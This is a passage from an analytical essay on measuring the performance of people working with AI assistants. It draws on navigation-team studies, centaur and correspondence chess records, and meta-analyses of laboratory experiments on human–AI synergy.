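The episode also suggests a test in which an evaluator could disable part of the system and measure performance repeatedly until it settles. A single test would have caught the team at its most chaotic if run right after the gyrocompass failed, or missed the earlier errors if run at the end. For an operator, the failure might be an outage, a new model that behaves differently, or the loss of a database.

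A person's score alone also depends on whether they are used to working with an assistant. Suppose an analyst who has organised the job around an assistant scores 30 in the first week without it, while a similar analyst who has always worked alone scores 40. If the first analyst scores 60 with the assistant, the uplift ratio is 2 against that analyst's own solo score and 1.5 against the other's. The larger figure includes the drop in solo performance that comes from depending on the assistant.

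### One operator without a crew

An operator who works only with an assistant has no experienced colleague to check the work. This matters politically, because colleagues can refuse to go along with a plan, but it also matters for accuracy. Tracing the analyst's overnight job the way Hutchins traced bearings shows where the gaps in checking are. The errors in this example are invented.

| Step | Possible error | Who or what could catch it |
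|---|---|---|
| The analyst writes the questions | A question leaves out a company's former name | The assistant, if it asks |
| The assistant searches the records | It searches the wrong year | The analyst, if the search log is easy to read |
| The assistant drafts a note | It copies a figure wrongly | Software that compares the note with the record |
| The analyst edits the note | The analyst deletes a correct warning | The assistant, if it rereads the final version |

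Two of these errors are the analyst's own. In a navigation team, several people might notice them, but here only the assistant can. A trial that measures only how well people catch an AI's mistakes would miss errors like these. The kind of loyalty the assistant has also matters. One that only follows instructions will search for the incomplete list of names, while one that pursues the operator's goals might point out that a name is missing.

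The operator meets some of the four conditions better than others. A skilled operator knows how to do the work. But the assistant works out of sight, whereas the novice's mark was on a chart that a colleague could see. The operator also has only one person's attention. A second AI could check the first one's work, though it may well make the same mistakes.

Seifert and Hutchins describe a similar choice on ships. Some teams had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who did none of the calculations and only watched for errors. Having the evaluator help with the calculations might have prevented some errors, but the team might also have caught fewer. An operator with an AI assistant can have one copy do the work and another watch for errors, but someone still has to read the warnings.

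Some of the protection doesn't depend on other people. A navigator working alone can still draw a third line, and Hutchins notes that speed markers help a solo pilot, who can spend less time looking at the dial but has no colleague to call out the speed. The analyst could add a check like the third line by having the assistant estimate the same trade from the exporting country's records and from the importing country's. A large gap between the two estimates would show that something was wrong, but not which estimate to believe. An evaluator could test how well such arrangements work by planting errors in both the assistant's output and the operator's instructions, then recording where each one is caught, if at all.

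Over time, the operator also loses a source of training. In the navigation teams, novices learned by having their mistakes corrected and hearing colleagues correct each other. Someone who starts a career with an assistant that does all the simple tasks may never learn how those tasks go wrong.

### Disputes over the theory

Button (1997), then a researcher at Xerox, reviewed Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* and admired the observations but rejected the theory. Button argued that a reader could remove all the language of cognition and computation and still understand just as well what the navigators were doing. Sociologists already had their own explanations of how people coordinate their work. Button also thought the computer was a mistaken model of the mind and that Hutchins had extended the mistake to groups.

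Button may well be right about the theory. The language of information processing could help an observer decide what to look for, such as whether two matching numbers come from the same source, but the observer could find that out without calling it cognition. The criticism doesn't undermine the method, because an evaluator needs only an accurate record of who passed what to whom, and what happened to it on the way.

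The sociologist Bruno Latour, writing in the same symposium as Keller and Bazerman, thought that Hutchins hadn't gone far enough. The engineers and cartographers who make the charts also put landmarks in place, so the landmarks that navigators sight are not simply part of nature. Nardi, responding to a comparison of theories by Halverson, similarly complains that distributed cognition has no fixed unit of analysis and that researchers define a new one for every situation. This is a problem for measurement because a well-organised customs database will make both the analyst and the assistant look more capable. An evaluator therefore has to say which tools and records belong to the system and give everyone the same ones.

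Latour also anticipated the objection that routine navigation is very different from producing new knowledge. He thought that scientific discoveries, too, come from groups and their instruments. The ship and cockpit studies can't show whether he was right, because they mostly concern procedures that people have refined over many years. An analyst's work is less regular, and it may sometimes depend on one good idea that researchers couldn't explain from a log of messages.

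Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds*, challenged the cockpit study more directly. They recorded pilots in simulators and asked them to talk through the recordings. They found that much of flying consists of practised sequences of movement. Pilots who fly more than one type of aircraft can slip into a sequence that belongs to a different cockpit. An account based on cards, dials and speech leaves out this way of forgetting a speed.

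Hutchins had acknowledged that crews sometimes miss these steps, occasionally with disastrous results. But the 1995 paper is a stylised account based largely on an airline's manual. Hutchins observed more than 100 flights and never saw a crew fail to set the approach speeds, so he had little opportunity to study how such failures happen. The two accounts are compatible, since a marker helps only if the pilot looks at it at the right moment, and habit may determine whether the pilot does. Similarly, an operator used to an assistant that never gets dates wrong may go on leaving dates unchecked after changing to one that does.

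None of this work measures how much the markers, the third bearing or the overlapping knowledge improve performance. Observation can show how errors arise and how people catch them, but it can't show the size of an effect, because nobody can observe the same landing with and without the markers. Even a count of errors leaves out any that both the team and the observer missed. Seifert and Hutchins wrote that they knew of no way to quantify the trade-offs they had described. Measuring an effect takes a controlled comparison, and Hutchins's *Distributed Cognition in Aviation* describes a project that set one up by installing a new autopilot interface in a NASA simulator and comparing it with the one in the Boeing 747-400. In a simulator, researchers can repeat the same approach with each interface.

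## Competition records: people playing chess with computers

Unlike a ship's entry into harbour, chess allows repeated comparisons. The same people have played under the same rules with and without computers, and organisers have kept the moves of thousands of their games. For most of that history the computer has been much stronger than its user, so chess is only an indirect guide to what a weak assistant can do. But it is the source of the popular claim that using AI well can matter more than skill at the task.

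Players have used chess programs, called *engines*, in three main formats. In *advanced chess*, which began in 1998, each of two players has a computer at the board. *Freestyle chess* allows any help, including other people and several computers at once. In *correspondence chess*, players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use computers. A *centaur* is a human player or team that may consult computers freely during the game.

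Chess also has a ready-made scale. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results, and the gap between two ratings predicts the weaker player's average score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Someone rated 1,000 points below an opponent should therefore score about 0.3 points in 100 games. These predictions depend only on the gap between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave them unchanged. It would change the ratios between ratings, however, so an uplift ratio calculated from ratings is meaningless. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) avoids this problem by subtracting scores instead of dividing them to calculate augmentation and synergy. It also classifies 84 chess studies published since 2023, only seven of which evaluated how well people and computers complement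 each other.

### A computer for each player

Garry Kasparov, then the world's best-known player, proposed advanced chess after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the first match, against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had a PC with an engine of his choice and a database of a few million games. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier.

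Kasparov's explanation was that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Both players could check a move before making it, so neither had to worry about blunders. The match is probably the closest chess comes to a skilled operator with a weaker assistant, because a 1998 PC engine calculated short sequences very well but was worse at strategy. Ten games are too few to prove much, but the explanation is plausible. If an assistant is good at one part of a job, people who used to win because they were better at that part lose their advantage.

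The León result doesn't show how much either man gained from using a computer, since both had the same help. The same is true of nearly all the evidence from centaur chess. When every competitor has an engine, the results show only who uses one best. If Kasparov had been the only player with a computer, the match would have been better evidence of how much an assistant helps someone whose opponent has none.

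### The amateurs who won in 2005

In 2005 the chess site Playchess held the first of eight large freestyle tournaments, with a first prize of $10,000. Each side had an hour for the game plus 15 seconds for every move. Two amateurs from New Hampshire won. Steven Cramton, a school sports coach, had a US rating of 1685, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, was rated 1381. Some of their opponents were grandmasters, holders of the game's highest title, with ratings about 1,000 points higher.

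The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers, one borrowed from Cramton's father. They mostly used the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, and occasionally two others. For each move they picked a few candidates, usually no more than three, from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each man then explored different lines on the computers. When one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

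They listed their strengths as opening preparation, thorough knowledge of how each engine judged certain kinds of position, and the ability to see past the engines' *horizon*, the point where a program stops looking ahead. Their weakness was complicated positions, which they couldn't always resolve in the time available. In an earlier match they nearly lost one game that way. In the next, they had a promising position but argued about how to continue, missed the best move and lost the advantage.

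The final was against Vladimir Dobrov, a grandmaster. He was also working with computers, and with a colleague rated above 2600, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). The first two games ended in draws. For the third, the amateurs switched to an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games between engines. Their 16th move came from a correspondence game he had found months earlier. By then, because each move added extra seconds, they had two minutes more than at the start, while Dobrov had about 54 minutes left. The 18th move was the first that Stephen hadn't prepared.

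They also overruled the engines. On move 23, nearly every program rated a quiet pawn move highest, but the amateurs moved their queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. Four moves later, Fritz still rated Dobrov's position as slightly better. By move 34, almost any engine would have rated it as lost. The amateurs drew the fourth game and won the match 2½ to 1½.

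### Kasparov's maxim

Kasparov drew a much-quoted lesson from the tournament: "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that the amateurs also beat stronger players who, in his view, used their machines less well.

The claim about computers has more support than the claim about stronger players. Kasparov reports that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Centaurs also kept winning the later tournaments in the series. The claim about stronger players depends heavily on the 2005 tournament, where one decisive game settled the final. If two equal teams draw half their games, one of them will still win a four-game match about 73% of the time. The amateurs had won several earlier matches, so luck probably doesn't fully explain their win. But grandmasters led the other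 three semifinalists, which suggests that chess skill still helped.

Kasparov also doesn't measure process separately from results. He describes how the winners worked but not how the losers did, and infers that the losers' process was worse because they lost. If "better process" means whatever the winners did, no result could contradict the maxim. To test it properly, researchers would describe the methods beforehand, assign them at random to players of known strength, and see which method did best.

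The winners were also two people, so they could divide the analysis and question each other's ideas, which an operator working alone can't do. A second person can also cause problems, as their argument in the earlier match shows. Much of the work that won the decisive game was done before it began. Someone who has tried an opening in hundreds of engine games may understand it better than a grandmaster who rarely plays it, so "weak human" is a misleading description of Stephen in that position.

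Preparation might reasonably count as part of the process, since the amateurs prepared with engines. If so, a trial has to include the months of preparation as well as the hour of playing time. An analyst who has spent a year building searches and templates with an assistant may finish a report in a morning, but it would be wrong to credit the whole gain to that morning's work with the assistant.

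### Centaurs against engines alone

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess data, made a larger comparison in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). He used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves from all eight freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008. He compared 850 freestyle performances, each of at least 100 moves, with 849 performances by computers playing alone in the same years. About half of the computer performances came from computer championships and half from long test matches between engines.

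The centaurs were far ahead at matching Stockfish's preferred move. Of the 100 performances with the highest match rates, 85 came from the freestyle tournaments, compared with about 50 expected if there were no difference. But the centaurs were slightly behind on average error, which measures how much worse a player's moves were than Stockfish's choice.

These findings can both be true. Suppose one player matches the engine on 70 moves out of 100 and loses 0.2 of a pawn on each of the others, while a second matches it on 60 and loses 0.1 on each of the others. The first player matches the engine more often but has an average error of 0.06 of a pawn, compared with 0.04 for the second. Average error is usually the better guide to strength, because a player who chooses a different but equally good move loses nothing.

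Regan attributed the centaurs' weaker results on error to the test matches, in which the engines did better than in the championships. Those matches also allowed more time than the freestyle games, which may account for some of the difference. An earlier version of Regan's study used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate moves. Many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so they may have scored well partly because the evaluating engine was related to the one they had used. Using Stockfish 4 instead reduces that problem. Freestyle rules also allowed a computer to enter with no human help, so some of the 850 performances may not have been by centaurs.

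The study therefore suggests that, up to 2008, the best centaurs played at least as well as the best engines alone on one reasonable measure, and about as well on another. It doesn't show a large synergy, and it can't show which human contributions mattered.

### When chess skill stopped mattering

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, asked what distinguishes good centaurs from bad ones. They followed 112 players from 39 national federations through three kinds of tournament between 2000 and 2017. In conventional chess, the players had no help. In centaur chess, they could consult an engine at any time. In engine chess, the engine played by itself after a person had chosen it, adjusted its settings and prepared its database. The players' average rating was slightly above 1,800, and their engines' average was 3,155.

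| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games analysed | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length, counting each side's moves | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Effect of stronger human play on winning | 22 points | None detected | None detected |
| Effect of skill with engines | Not applicable | 7.6 points more wins | 8.4 points fewer losses |

In conventional chess, a player one standard deviation (183 rating points) better than average was 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose. In centaur games, where players use an engine, the same advantage lowered the chance of losing by perhaps two percentage points and had no detectable effect on the chance of winning.

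The engine's rating didn't predict results either, but engines may still have mattered. Anyone could download a leading engine cheaply or for free, so competitors had little reason to use a much worse one, and small differences between very strong engines decided few games. A trial that gives every participant the same assistant likewise can't show how much the assistant's quality matters.

Skill in centaur and engine tournaments did predict results. Krakowski and colleagues rated each player on earlier results in these tournaments, much as Elo ratings use earlier results in ordinary chess. A centaur one standard deviation above average on this rating was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. That is about a third of the effect of playing strength in conventional chess, but wins were also scarcer in centaur chess. If the players won half of all decisive games, their chance of winning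 a centaur game was about 23%, so an extra 7.6 points meant about a third more wins.

This rating comes from past results, so the finding is partly just that people who had won before tended to win again. But it also shows that the differences between players persisted, which luck wouldn't explain. People who had used more different engines lost fewer centaur games, while the number of games they had played with engines made no difference.

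The engine-chess figure is much less certain. It comes from 122 games, and the effect was no longer significant in the 74 games with engine ratings. The marginal effect printed beside the 8.4-point figure also implies a far larger change, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint.

Krakowski and colleagues found no connection between chess skill and skill as a centaur, and weak signs that stronger chess players did worse in engine chess. The winners' backgrounds fit this pattern. The researchers could trace 12 of 20 winners of centaur and engine tournaments. Ten of them had studied computing or data science, and only six had an official chess rating. Those ratings averaged 1,994, just under the level that the US federation calls "expert". These findings are better evidence for Kasparov's maxim than the 2005 final because they cover many tournaments.

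But strong players may have stopped entering centaur tournaments. In 2005 the average centaur was rated 2,462, close to the 2,487 average in conventional games. By 2014 the centaur average had dropped to 1,928. Krakowski and colleagues got the same results from the first four years alone, before most of that decline, and concluded that strong players left because their skill no longer won games. That seems reasonable, but the study still followed people who chose to compete and didn't assign anyone to a format.

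None of this shows that a centaur beats an engine playing alone, because the three formats had separate tournaments and even in engine chess a person had set up the program. The study compares operators with one another, so it does not directly measure augmentation or synergy.

### What the skill might consist of

Krakowski and colleagues looked for an account of how people add value in engine chess but found none. Competitors keep their settings secret, but in their report the 2005 winners attributed part of their success to knowing how each engine evaluated particular positions.

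Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated teams of a human and a chess engine. They paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a third program, the manager, chose between their suggestions. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish.

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
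|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Expert manager, looking one move deep | 0.48 |
| Expert manager, best result | 0.50 |
| Manager trained on the team's results | 0.54 |
| Manager that could simulate how each choice would turn out | 0.80 |

The expert manager was a strong engine that would have scored 0.94 playing alone at its deepest setting, but as a manager it never got the team above 0.50. It judged each suggested move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when two weaker players would. The trained manager did better, although it received only the position and not the suggested moves, because it had learned from results which partner tended to do better in similar positions.

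The last row shows how much the team could have gained from better choices, but no real manager could reach it because that program had access to the opponent's decision rules. The program rarely sided with the weaker partner, which suggests that a few decisions account for most of the benefit. The expert and trained managers still produced some synergy when one partner was slightly stronger, but neither did when the gap was wide. No people took part, so the simulation shows that this kind of skill can exist, but not that human centaurs have it.

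Time also limits what a person can contribute. *What are humans still good for* (2013), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, summarised a discussion among computer-chess enthusiasts. A person could tell the engine which lines to ignore, notice where engines gave different results and make them search deeper, decide when to stop analysing, and set traps in the opening. Around 2008, the best centaurs were stronger than engines in 90-minute games. By 2013 some in the discussion thought this advantage had gone, though people still helped when they had a day per move. In games lasting a minute or less, people had added nothing for some time.

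As engines improved, they made fewer mistakes for a person to correct. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe human intervention at that stage as an "asymmetric error channel", meaning that a person can improve the engine's choice only slightly but can make it much worse. They think people may still contribute by choosing and directing the tools.

### Correspondence chess and the ceiling of draws

Any contribution people still make should be easiest to see in correspondence chess, where they have the most time. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, described how he did it in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). Before the latest engines, he could still win by out-researching his opponents. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new 12th move he had prepared before the game. The move seems to lose a piece, and engines that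 didn't look far enough ahead rejected it. Edwards had the idea and used a computer to confirm it.

Engines based on neural networks then made such discoveries much harder. In the world final, Edwards won two games, one through an opponent's clerical error, and drew 14. His most ambitious effort was a 119-move game against Sergey Osipov, in which he planned to provoke Black into advancing one pawn, square by square, until the position collapsed. It took 37 moves to get the pawn to the square before the critical ones. Edwards believed he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. He tried another plan, but the game ended in a draw.

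Edwards denies that the best computer simply won. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he wrote that people had inspired and directed the long manoeuvres and the new opening moves, while computers checked them. He thought that engines were still poor at long-term planning when the pawns were locked in place. The Osipov game partly supports him, since he had a plan and carried out much of it. But the plan didn't produce a win, and without a game played by an unattended engine from the same position, nobody can say whether the engine would have done worse.

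Of the 136 games in that final, 119 were drawn, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a post on a chess forum. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Without that player's games, 116 of 120 (97%) were draws. Some of these draws were deliberate. Edwards told an interviewer, in Carter's *GM Jon Edwards* (2023), that as Black he looked for the quickest and cleanest route to a draw, and got one in all eight games.

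*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), an official ICCF document, records 126 draws and ten wins in the next final. All ten wins followed from the sudden death of one competitor, the former champion A. S. Dronov. Ten players now share the title. The ICCF couldn't find 17 qualified people willing to play in the following final, so it started that final with 15.

This is a *ceiling effect*, in which everyone above a certain level gets the same score, so the measure can't distinguish between them. In chess, a player who never makes a losing mistake will at least draw, and two such players will always draw with each other. As play approaches that level, differences in skill have less effect on results.

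As the share of drawn games, d, rises, it takes more games to show that one player is better than another. Suppose the better player wins 60% of the games that aren't drawn. To be reasonably sure that the difference isn't chance, that player's average score has to be two standard errors above one half, which takes about 100/(1 − d) − 4 games.

| Share of games drawn | Better player's average score | Games needed |
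|---|---|---|
| 39% | 0.561 | 160 |
| 54% | 0.546 | 213 |
| 77% | 0.523 | 431 |
| 97% | 0.503 | about 3,300 |
| 100% | 0.500 | No number is enough |

Each player in a 17-person final has only 16 games, so even if one finalist were clearly better at working with engines, the results would be very unlikely to show it. The draws would look the same whether every finalist contributed a great deal or only entered the engine's moves, so they don't prove that people add nothing.

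The ceiling can explain only a little of why chess skill stopped predicting results in the study by Krakowski and colleagues. Between conventional and centaur chess, the share of decisive games fell by about a quarter, from 61% to 46%, while the effect of playing strength on winning almost vanished. Skill with engines also still predicted wins in the same centaur games. The engine chess data covered only 122 games, 77% of them draws, so the study could easily have missed a real effect there.

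People can still make the results worse. One finalist lost 13 games when strong engines were cheap and legal, though the reason isn't recorded. A person also made the clerical error that gave Edwards a win. It is still unknown whether anyone improves on the engine. Entering an engine with no operator, running on similar hardware for the same number of days, would help test this. If it lost games that centaurs drew, the people would be adding something, but if it drew every game, they would be adding nothing to the score.

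Even then, they might be finding better moves that the result doesn't reflect. Experimenters could start games from positions where one side is close to losing, so that small differences in skill decide more of them. They could measure errors move by move, as Regan did, if the judging engine is stronger than the players. They could cut the time allowed until fewer games are drawn. The same remedies apply outside chess. If two analysts with assistants both find every suspicious shipment in a set of customs records, a harder set or an earlier deadline may show which is better.

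A chess score measures a player only against an opponent, so if both sides improve equally, the average score stays at one half while the quality of play rises. Edwards checked his old correspondence games with modern engines and found serious errors in almost all of them, including games he had been proud of, so today's drawn games are probably far better than the ones he used to win.

### Why chess is a favourable case

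Chess suits human–computer teams unusually well. Checking, which takes the most effort in the attempt-and-check model, takes almost none in chess. The goal never changes, and nobody has to explain it to the machine. Both players can see the whole board, whereas in poker, as Kasparov notes, hidden cards leave room for bluffing. An operator can play hundreds of practice games and learn from a clear result each time. The engine is about as loyal as an assistant can be, since it never refuses a request or works for the other side.

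These conditions made it easy for amateurs to get a lot out of their computers. They also made it easy for engines to overtake the people using them, because a program that can check its own moves and learn from clear results doesn't need much human judgement. An analyst's work is harder to check, and its results are less clear. It may take hours to find out whether a note about a foreign ministry is right, and the analyst may never learn the answer, so the operator's own expertise is often the only check available.

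The finding that chess skill stopped mattering probably won't apply to most skilled work, at least while the assistant is weaker than its operator. Krakowski and colleagues expect experts to keep more of their value in business, where goals conflict and past data may be a poor guide. Their example is perfumers, who now work with data scientists and AI to develop fragrances. The software takes over some of the problem-solving, but it can't smell a fragrance or predict how it will make people feel.

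## Laboratory experiments comparing the person, the AI and the pair

In laboratory experiments, researchers can give the same tasks to people alone, to the AI alone and to people working with the AI, then compare the scores. Chess tournaments seldom show how the same people would have done alone, or how an engine would have done without them. Several hundred experiments now compare people with and without AI, and about 160 of them also test the AI alone.

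### Two summaries of the evidence

The newest summary, an October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, pools 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments, which produced 171 of the results, also tested the AI alone. In those, pairs did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35).

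Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation), with a small correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 puts the average pair above about 70% of people working alone. The same g can correspond to different uplift ratios (U), depending on the average and spread of the scores. If people alone average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, pairs average 65.3 and U is 1.09. With a standard deviation of 20, pairs average 70.6 and U is 1.18.

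The same team had already found this pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covered mostly older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Pairs beat people alone by 0.64 and fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.23. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that AI usually helps people without making the pair better than both partners.

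The averages are still a poor guide to any particular pair. In both analyses, more than 90% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Gains over people working alone were also larger in small experiments, which may mean that some failures went unpublished and that 0.53 and 0.64 are too high. The −0.35 shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting numbers. A second AI checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors, but the researchers' own checks were small.

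The comparison with the better partner is also slightly biased against the pair. Even if the person, the AI and the pair were all equally good, chance would push one of the two solo scores above the other, and the analysis would compare the pair with the higher score. If each score had the noise of a group of 50 people, this bias alone would give an average of about −0.08, so it can explain only a small part of the shortfall.

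### When the person is the stronger partner

The overall synergy figure is of little use for judging a weak assistant, because the AI was the stronger partner in 249 of the 370 results in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues also analysed those results separately from the rest.

| Stronger alone | Results | Pair compared with the person | Pair compared with the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|
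| Person | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| AI | 249 | 0.73 | −0.53 |

As with U and S, the two comparisons are the same when the person is stronger than the AI. The paper's main text gives 0.46 for synergy in this group and its supplement gives 0.40 for augmentation, but the figures differ only because the calculation estimates both groups together. The 2024 finding of "synergy when the human is stronger" therefore means only that a weaker AI helped the person.

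Much of the apparent conflict between the 2026 analysis and the 2024 paper comes from their different baselines. In the 2026 analysis, pairs beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. The 2024 results follow the same order when measured against the person, with a larger gain from a stronger AI (0.73) than from a weaker one (0.39). The 2024 paper's headline result compared pairs with the better partner, which turned the larger gain into a loss. In one of its experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI that scored 73% by itself, so the pair did 14 points better than the person alone but four points worse than the AI alone.

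The baselines can't explain the rest of the difference. They are identical when the person is stronger than the AI, so the 0.39 from 2024 and the absence of a wide margin in 2026 describe the same quantity, which appears to be smaller in the newer data. The material may be one reason. In the 2024 data, people gained about twice as much from AI on images (0.84) as on text (0.41), and experiments with generative AI probably use more text. Another may be the small number of experiments, since the person was stronger in only some of the 54. Chance may also contribute. When the person and the AI are nearly equal, an experiment whose participants happen to do well alone will be classed as "person stronger", and the pair will look worse by comparison.

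A weak assistant probably helps on average, by between very little and 0.39 standard deviations. A gain of 0.39 would put the average pair above about 65% of people working alone. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams in assessing research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) points towards the lower end of that range, but its participants worked in teams, so they already had colleagues to catch their mistakes.

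An AI can help a person a great deal on some tasks even when it is less accurate than the person. The hotel-review researchers also had people classify pictures of birds, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. People alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

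A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, exactly one of them would be right on about 36% of the bird pictures. To reach 90% accuracy overall, people must have sided with the right one in about 86% of those cases, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. On the hotel reviews, exactly one would be right in about 48% of cases, and people sided with the right one in about 60% of those. Always following the AI would have raised that to 69%.

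The person need not always judge correctly whether to trust themselves or the AI. Campagner and colleagues found that synergy is possible despite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's errors, as long as the person and the AI tend to be wrong about different cases.

### Dividing the work

In most of the decision experiments from 2020 to 2023, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the person then chose the final one. This duplicates the work and makes the pair's result depend on the person's choice. The alternative is to give each partner the parts of the task it does better.

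In the 2026 analysis, pairs who divided the work did better than other pairs, whether compared with people alone (p = 0.005) or with the better partner (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so the second result could easily be chance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in ways that matter more than the division itself.

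Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had planned a division in advance, and they show how much depends on the plan.

| Task | Who did what | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing physiotherapy patients | Therapist corrected the features the AI relied on, and the AI made the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Classifying images | AI kept the images on which it expected to be surer than the person, and passed on the rest | 67% | 75% | 84% |
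| Summarising posts | AI wrote a draft, and the person edited it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

The summaries are the only one of the three cases with a weaker AI, and the only one in which the pair did worse than the person. The editors may have kept too much of the AI's draft. They may also have saved time, which a quality score doesn't measure. A single experiment isn't conclusive, but this one gives some reason for caution about the most common way to use a chatbot, which is to ask for a draft and tidy it up. An analyst with a weak assistant might do better to write the note themselves and have the assistant find and tabulate the customs records.

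The kind of task seems to matter too. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27 when they chose an answer or estimated a number, but better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain is based on 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides more naturally between person and AI, because a good idea from the person still takes a lot of routine work to carry out.

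### Learning when to trust the assistant

Participants can make good choices between their own answer and the AI's only if they know what the AI is good at. Most experiments gave them little chance to find out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and 30 tasks (the median), and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback to any participants.

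Even with feedback, thirty tasks would give a participant little evidence of how reliable the assistant is. Suppose the participant sees ten questions of each of three kinds. An assistant that is right 70% of the time on one kind will usually get between five and nine of those ten right, so the participant could easily conclude that it is right only half the time, or that it hardly ever fails.

Berger and colleagues compared the pairs' shortfall or gain against the better partner with and without feedback.

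| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Results where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

The first row is weak evidence, because the data favour an effect of feedback by only a little over two to one and either figure could plausibly be zero. The evidence in the second row is stronger, at about 21 to one, though the 0.30 comes from only 24 results. It also helps explain why the 2024 analysis found that explanations made no difference on average, when many researchers had expected them to help. An explanation may give people a reason to believe the AI whether or not the AI is right. If they also see the correct answer afterwards, they can learn which explanations to distrust.

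No study in the set assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding each feature from the 2024 analysis in turn, and the direction of the results stayed the same. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also note that most studies report a single average over all tasks, which hides any learning. If participants get 60% right in the first half and 80% in the second, the reported average is 70%, but 80% better predicts how they would do the next day. In three studies with records of individual tasks, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had useful signals about its reliability.

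Laboratory averages may greatly underestimate how well an operator who has used one assistant every day for a year can judge its answers. But people learn best from prompt, accurate feedback, and an analyst may wait years to learn whether a note was right.

### Solo ability and collaborative ability

If people differ in how well they use an assistant, a trial needs a way to measure that skill separately from skill at the task. Riedl and Weidmann built one from *item response theory*, a method that exam boards use to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. Their model gives each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, while allowing for the difficulty of the questions. A simplified version is

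log-odds of a right answer alone = θ − d

log-odds of a right answer with AI = κ + m − d

Here θ is the person's solo ability, κ is their collaborative ability, d is the question's difficulty and m is the particular AI model's contribution. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong, so zero means a 50% chance of being right. The full model also includes moment-to-moment changes in a person's behaviour.

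The same advantage from an AI looks very different on easy and hard questions when it is measured in percentages or ratios. Log-odds avoid this problem. If a person's ability is 0 alone and 1 with the AI (κ + m), their advantage is 1 however hard the question is.

| Question | Right alone | Right with AI | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (d = −2) | 88% | 95% | 1.1 |
| Medium (d = 0) | 50% | 73% | 1.5 |
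| Hard (d = 2) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |

An experimenter could double the uplift ratio just by choosing harder questions. A model that estimates question difficulty can separate its effect from that of the person's skill.

In Riedl and Weidmann's experiment, 667 people answered the same kinds of questions with and without AI, on subjects that included physics and moral reasoning. Riedl and Weidmann found that the ability to answer alone and the ability to answer with AI are separate, which agrees with the chess result for skill with engines.

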